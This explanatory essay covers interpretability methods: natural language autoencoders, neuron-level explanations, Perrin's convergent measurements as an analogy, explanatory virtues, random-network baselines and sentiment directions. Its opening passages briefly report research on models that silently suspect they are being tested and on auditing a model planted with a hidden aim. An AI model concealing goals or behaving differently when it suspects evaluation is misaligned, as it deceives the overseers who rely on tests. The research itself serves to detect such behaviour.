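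The researchers also checked the descriptions against other evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the network reported 491 without mentioning the error. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The training data is the stronger check, because an attribution graph depends on a replacement model that may have its own faults.

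It is harder to verify whether a network suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect this suspicion, for example by making test prompts more realistic, and mentions of testing in the descriptions rose or fell as expected. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those evaluations the network never wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers consider these figures useful for comparing conditions but not as measurements of how strongly the network believes anything.

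### Errors that do not spoil the reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. These checks cover only claims about the text, which readers can compare with the text itself, so they do not show how often the descriptions are wrong about the network's internal processing.

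The verbaliser could also infer things that the activation does not contain. In one test, AI agents used a natural language autoencoder to investigate a network with a planted hidden aim, and could discover the aim without seeing the network's training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of that network, so it may have drawn partly on what it had already learned. This matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents, though not to an auditor who only wants to find the aim.

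*How robust are natural language autoencoders* directly tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. It compares two autoencoders trained on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, one that began with ordinary summaries and one that began with summaries Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Claims judged plausible after training |
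|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstruct the activations almost equally well, but the ordinary version's claims are plausible about eleven times as often as the other's, and neither version is often right. Training for reconstruction lowered the share of plausible claims in the ordinary version from 21% to 7.6%, though it did remove useless material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, the sentence disappeared within the first eighth of the training.

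This is probably because a small part of each description supplies most of the information used in the reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and an autoencoder that began with only the paragraph about that token reached 0.67. The false statements might also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can use.

These were small autoencoders with little training data. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, along with 28% of its claims about named things and 24% about details. But it explained less of the variance, about 61%. Across these systems, a higher reconstruction score did not go with more accurate descriptions.

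### Returning to single neurons

In November 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, reconsiders the evidence that had discouraged people, including a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Cammarata instead blames design flaws in early image networks, and reports that 99–100% of neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements.

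In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its main groups of neurons on each run, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second system used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text. Predicted activations also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

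A neuron that activates on seemingly unrelated inputs can still have a coherent effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

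The remixing argument also doesn't apply to neurons. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1 and turn negative values into zero, so they output 1 and 0. If someone rotates the inputs by 45° to get their sum and difference, applies the same rule, and rotates back, the result is 1 and −1, so the network would compute something different. The network's own operations therefore single out the neurons, whereas an autoencoder's latents depend partly on the researcher's choice of data and penalty.

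This makes neurons real parts of the mechanism, but descriptions of them can still be wrong. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire that the result depends on which prompts researchers test. Researchers study networks in large part to anticipate harmful behaviour in unusual situations, and the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off might matter there even if they hardly affect the average loss. Random text is also an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "legal language" would rule most of it out.

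In practice, neurons have worked fairly well without any extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a network's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

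### Rival mechanisms or alternative coordinates

Two readable accounts of the same network can differ without contradicting each other. A sailor can say that an island lies 3 km east and 4 km north, or 5 km away on a bearing of 37°. Anyone can convert one description into the other, and no observation could favour either.

If Hipparchus's eccentric and epicycle are only recipes for calculating the sun's position, they don't conflict, since they add the same two vectors in a different order. They became rivals when people like Adrastus took them as claims about which solid bodies exist in the heavens.

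The latents for speech and music and those for their sum and difference are likewise alternative coordinates. Music can be removed from a recording that has both by lowering the music latent from 4 to 0, or by lowering the sum from 5.66 to 2.83 and raising the difference from 0 to 2.83. Both changes produce the same activation, so the rest of the network responds identically. Olah similarly argues that if autoencoders in general only describe what activations contain, a poor choice of features makes a network harder to understand but does not mislead anyone about how it computes.

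The two sets of latents become rivals if a researcher claims that the next layer uses one set and not the other. For example, a later neuron might respond to music regardless of how much speech there is. The researcher could test this by varying the speech while holding the music constant. The memorising transcoder and the real absolute-value units are already rivals, because they give different outputs for (0.8, 0.8, 0). The cross-layer lookup table agrees with its network on every possible input, but it is also a rival, because it wrongly implies that the second layer could be disconnected without harm.

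Explanations based on neurons and on autoencoder latents could be compatible or could conflict. An autoencoder might have separate latents for password software and for the Gospels, while Llama has one neuron that promotes "John". These explanations are compatible if the latents classify the contexts and the neuron is part of how both lead to "John". They conflict if the latents are said to act through entirely separate parts of the network, because switching off the neuron should then change the effect of at most one latent.

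Converting between neurons and latents is also imperfect in practice, because the neurons in an MLP account for everything it outputs, while an autoencoder leaves some of the activity unexplained. If a rare behaviour depends on the unexplained activity, a researcher could find the neurons responsible for it but no corresponding latents.

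## What can decide between explanations that fit equally well

At the end of the nineteenth century, physicists and chemists could explain much of what they observed either with atoms or without them. Duhem and the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald preferred to rely on thermodynamics, which predicted the direction of chemical reactions from measurable quantities such as heat, without assuming atoms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* explains, they also pointed out that chemists could use formulas such as H₂O without believing in atoms, by reading the symbols as the proportions in which substances combine. Jean Perrin's experiments, begun in 1908, persuaded Ostwald and most other doubters that atoms exist, but not Duhem.

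### Perrin's count of molecules

Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. He studied Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid. Perrin reasoned that if molecules cause this motion by striking the grains, the grains should behave like very heavy gas molecules. They should thin out with height, as air does, but over a much shorter distance because they weigh more.

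In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), Perrin gives figures that are enough for a rough calculation. The density of oxygen halves with every 5 km of height. In one of his mixtures of resin grains and water, the density of the grains halved every 0.006 mm, a distance about 830 million times shorter. Each grain therefore weighed about 830 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for the water's buoyancy. A resin grain 0.00075 mm across and 1.2 times as dense as water has an effective mass of about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, which gives

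mass of an oxygen molecule ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ / 830,000,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams

Avogadro's number ≈ 32 / (5.3 × 10⁻²³) ≈ 60 × 10²².

Perrin's careful measurements gave 68 × 10²² for Avogadro's number, and the modern value is 60.2 × 10²². Someone who ignored molecules might have expected the grains to sink to the bottom, which would have made the calculated number infinite, or to spread out evenly, which would have made it zero.

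Albert Einstein had derived formulas for how far a grain should drift and turn in a given time, which also contain Avogadro's number. Perrin measured both effects, using tiny flaws in larger grains to track their rotation. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1926) lists his results from height, drift and rotation as 68.2, 68.8 and 65 × 10²². In *Atoms* (1913), Perrin collected thirteen values from his own work and other people's, six of which are shown in the table.

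| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Height distribution of grains | 68.3 |
| Diffusion of grains | 69 |
| Light from hot bodies | 64 |
| Electric charge on small spheres | 68 |
| Energy given off by radium | 60 |

Perrin concluded that this agreement gave the existence of molecules a "probability bordering on certainty".

### Why agreement counted for more than precision

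The thirteen values ranged from 60 to 75 and averaged 66, about 10% too high. They were still strong evidence for molecules, because the methods could go wrong in different ways. A mistake about the viscosity of gases would not affect a measurement of radium, so there would be no reason to expect similar numbers from the two methods if there were no molecules to count.

Repeating one method cannot provide this kind of support. If a method has a constant bias *b* and a random error *s*, the typical error of the average of *n* measurements is

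error = √(*b*² + *s*² / *n*).

Suppose the bias is 8, roughly the amount by which Perrin's height measurements were too high, and the random error is 5. The typical error falls from 9.4 for one measurement to 8.02 for the average of a hundred, and more measurements can never bring it below 8. A second method with a different bias can reveal the first method's bias. Perrin saw that his methods had different biases. He said that better measurements would improve the result from height, but not the values from the theory of gases, whose main uncertainty came from simplifying assumptions.

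However, the methods must be independent. The philosopher Robert Hudson objects that agreement can mislead when every method relies on the same doubtful assumption, and he thinks Perrin mainly used his height measurements as a standard for checking the others. Eleven of the thirteen values were too high, which suggests that the methods may have shared some errors. In *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Chen and Hricko argue that Perrin gave good reason to believe that matter consists of separate, countable particles, but did not confirm every claim about them in the theories he used.

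In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), van Fraassen argues that Perrin completed a century of work that made atomic theory fully testable. He doubts that the episode was about proving that atoms exist. In his view, scientists require experiments to determine the value of every important quantity in a theory, and different methods of determining it must agree. Atomic theory had long failed to meet this standard. John Dalton's early version involved the proportions in which elements combine, the structure of molecules and the relative weights of atoms. Chemists could calculate any one of these from the other two, but they could measure only the proportions.

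Perrin explained how to state his results without mentioning molecules. Each of his thirteen methods has an equation for Avogadro's number, and combining them to eliminate the number leaves twelve equations between observable quantities. One of these uses the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron to predict how fast grains diffuse in water. Duhem could have welcomed such connections as part of a natural classification. But Perrin warned against discarding molecules, since nobody would have found the equations without them, and someone who discards them has no explanation for why the equations hold.

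The lesson applies to interpretability under either reading. Raising a circuit's faithfulness from 96% to 99% does little to rule out a rival that also scores 99%. Testing for the same intermediate quantity both by swapping activations and by predicting which mistakes the network will make is more informative, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Three circuit searches that all set the removed components to zero would share a weakness, so their agreement would add much less evidence.

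### Simplicity

Two research groups once analysed the same network and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from this case and collect criteria for choosing between explanations from several schools of philosophy of science. They call these criteria explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Among explanations that are testable and describe causes, they give most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. They measure the last of these with the score

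score = log(probability of the data according to the explanation) − complexity.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. For example, adding an epicycle that slightly improves the fit raises the score only if the improvement outweighs the added complexity. This criterion makes Duhem's "good sense" about contrived theories more explicit, but it requires a way to measure complexity.

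Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank explanations differently. Suppose one autoencoder describes each activation with 10 latents from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses 6 latents from a dictionary of a million. The second is simpler if we count active latents. But identifying each latent takes about 10 bits in the first dictionary and 20 in the second, so listing the active latents takes about 100 bits for the first autoencoder and 120 for the second. The first therefore has the shorter description, unless recording each latent's strength takes more than 5 further bits, in which case the second does.

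A trained network may also have no tendency towards solutions that people find simple. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts from random weights and makes a series of small improvements, so it can reach only the solutions those improvements lead to. The error it reduces doesn't depend on how easily a person could describe the solution. A duplicate route to the same answer may survive because removing it wouldn't reduce the error. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, which favours a kind of simplicity, but an algorithm with small weights can still be hard to describe.

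The explanation that is simplest by human standards can be wrong. To add modulo 113, most people would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The network that learned this task used sines and cosines at five frequencies instead. Simplicity is more useful for rejecting explanations that only list the data, such as the codebooks that can align a network with any algorithm.

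Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs, which test simplicity and accuracy together. A program uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. Running the modular-addition network on all 12,769 pairs would prove its exact accuracy but require no understanding. A good explanation allows a shorter proof of nearly the same accuracy, while a poor one gives a weaker guarantee or saves little work. This method ties simplicity to the network's weights, but nobody yet knows how to use it to get useful guarantees for large networks.

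### New interventions and new inputs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which preferring the smallest explanation gives the wrong result. Its input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit leaves every output unchanged, so a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both fit perfectly. Both are smaller than the full network, and because A and B play identical roles, no measure of simplicity could justify choosing between them.

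The table shows what happens when the input is 0 and a researcher sets one unit to 1.

| Explanation | Predicted output if A is set to 1 | Predicted output if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

Neither of the two smallest explanations passes the test. It is most convincing when nobody used these interventions to build the explanation, for the same reason that Duhem valued predictions of unknown facts. But someone has to think of the right intervention first, which is easy with two units and much harder in a large network, where a second pathway may become active only on certain inputs.

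Success on new inputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness, is easier to test. New inputs of a familiar kind can show that an explanation fits only the old ones, and inputs chosen because the explanation seems likely to fail on them are a harder test. But a failure does not always refute the explanation. If a network calculates large sums but has memorised small ones, an account of how it calculates could be right about the large sums and still fail on the small ones.

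An explanation that covers several behaviours at once also deserves extra credit, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure with the ratio

probability of all the results together / product of the probabilities of each result alone.

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head does the same job in ten tasks, and gives an even chance that removing it will harm any given task. If the job is the same in every task, removing the head should harm all ten or none, so the chance that it harms all ten is 0.5. If the head's role in each task is independent of its role in the others, that chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Harm to all ten would favour the unified explanation by 512 to 1, even though both explanations predicted each single result equally well.

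Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit research for usually studying one behaviour at a time. They mention the attention heads that continue repeated sequences as an exception, because language models reuse them in many tasks. But researchers shouldn't assume in advance that even closely related behaviours share a mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use one mechanism to add numbers and another to describe addition.

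### Testing explanations against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for testing so many places at once. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

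The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should say which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which other explanations they considered, and how uncertain the result is. They should also compare the result with stated alternatives, for example by repeating the whole analysis on random networks and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

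If none of 100 random networks scores as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If ten do, *p* is about 0.11, and the score is weak evidence that training produced what the researchers found. The paper applied this test to probes on two language models.

| Model and quantity | Better than simple guessing? | Better than random networks? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: whether a film review is positive | Yes, at every layer | Not at any layer |
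| BERT: part of speech | Yes | Only in the middle layers |
| Pythia-160M: location of a named place | Yes | Yes, by the final layers |

Random networks also preserve traces of words such as "excellent" and "awful" that a probe can use, so these results do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. BERT's advantage over random networks on sentiment grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might detect it. For locations, the random networks kept the trained vectors for each token, and those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

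The paper acknowledges that beating random networks is only a first step. Both the Clock and the Pizza explanations of modular addition would easily pass this test, so only a direct comparison could decide between them. Researchers can also make a favoured explanation win by comparing it with weak rivals. The paper's proposal would require them to list the rivals they tested. Readers could then notice an omission, but not a rival that nobody has thought of. When several explanations remain tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

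### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can check their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that translates readable code into the weights of a transformer. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 readable programs with matching transformers. They wrote many of the programs by hand because GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right.

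Compiled networks differ from ordinary ones in obvious ways, so *InterpBench* (2024) uses compiled transformers as a guide for training 85 new networks, which learn to respond to swaps of their components as the compiled ones do. It also trains a six-layer network to contain a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small.

Tests on networks with known mechanisms have exposed faults in some tools. Olah's transcoder reproduced the outputs of an absolute-value network by memorising a common input, and a cross-layer transcoder represented a two-step network as a one-step network. Nobody would have recognised these errors without knowing the true mechanisms. But Sun and Toneva's method for comparing algorithms did distinguish networks that sort a list from networks that count its members.

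A tool's failure on a network with a known mechanism is stronger evidence than its success. If a tool cannot find a mechanism that its users put there, they have little reason to trust it elsewhere. But a tool that succeeds may still fail on ordinary networks, which often contain backup components and units with several roles. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled transformers are limited in realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. The networks in *InterpBench* are closer to ordinary ones, but their training pushed them towards a mechanism chosen in advance.

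The Tracr paper also suggests replacing a component of a trained network with a compiled one. If the network works as well as before, the researcher has understood what the original component does for the inputs tested, though it may do it by different steps.

### Whether a language model represents sentiment along one direction

We can apply Duhem's test to the claim that a language model represents a review's sentiment along one direction, which corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. The claim is that this sum is high for favourable reviews and low for unfavourable ones, and that the model uses it to tell them apart.

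The first piece of evidence is that a linear probe can separate positive from negative reviews using BERT's activations. This could be because BERT computes sentiment, or because the activations only preserve the words and the probe learns to infer sentiment from them. Random networks can help distinguish these explanations, because they also preserve the words but have learned nothing about sentiment. The probe did not do detectably better on the trained network than on random ones at any layer. The probe result therefore shows that sentiment can be read from BERT's activations, but not that BERT computes it.

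Interventions support a stronger claim about other models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing a sentiment direction while a model classified sentences from film reviews eliminated 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that started at 90%, with guessing at 50%, would fall to about 60%. This result also fits a rival explanation, that the direction only marks emotional words where they occur. Commas can test that explanation because they have no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%, so the model must have gathered information there from earlier words and used it later.

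Removing the direction doesn't show whether the model uses the information along it or only needs a steady signal there, as Qwen3-0.6B needed one from its 12 "capital city" neurons. Swapping the direction's value between a favourable and an unfavourable review would test this, because it keeps the values in their normal range. If the model's answer changes to match the swapped value, that supports the claim that the model uses information along this direction to classify such sentences.

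Agreement between independent methods could strengthen the case for an explanation. Suppose one researcher finds a direction by training a probe on film reviews, and another finds one by searching for effective swaps in restaurant reviews. If the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, that would be unlikely to happen by chance, because two random directions in a model with 768 activations per token typically have a similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.04. But the two results could still share an error if both sets of reviews have the same misleading pattern.

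For example, the direction might represent the emotional tone of the words and not the reviewer's verdict. Tone and verdict usually match, so this explanation also fits all the evidence so far. They differ in a review that calls a film "bleak and heartbreaking" but urges everyone to see it. If the direction's value is low for such reviews, and raising it makes the model describe the film as cheerful without changing its answer about whether the reviewer recommends it, then the direction represents tone. Until someone has done this experiment, it is safer to claim only that the direction carries information associated with sentiment.

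A separate problem is whether the model represents sentiment with only one direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether models combine a shared direction with further components that depend on how a text uses sentiment. It compares positive and negative versions of the same event, separates what the differences have in common from what varies with usage, and tests the varying part with interventions. Both explanations predict that a probe will work and that removing the shared direction will do a lot of damage. They make different predictions about what happens when a researcher swaps values from a favourable review into an unfavourable one.

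| What the researcher swaps | If there is only one direction | If usage also matters |
|---|---|---|
| The shared direction | The model's answer changes completely | It changes partly |
| The shared direction and the component for the same usage | No further change | It changes completely |
| The shared direction and the component for a different usage | No further change | It changes less than with the matching component |

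To compare the two accounts fairly, the researcher should judge "completely" by the effect of swapping all the activations at the same place, and test on reviews that weren't used to find the directions. The 76% result can't decide between the accounts, because the remaining 24% might depend on other components or might come from a slight error in estimating a single direction. The result supports the narrower claim that a single direction accounts for most of the model's ability to classify the sentences tested, though other directions may also contribute.
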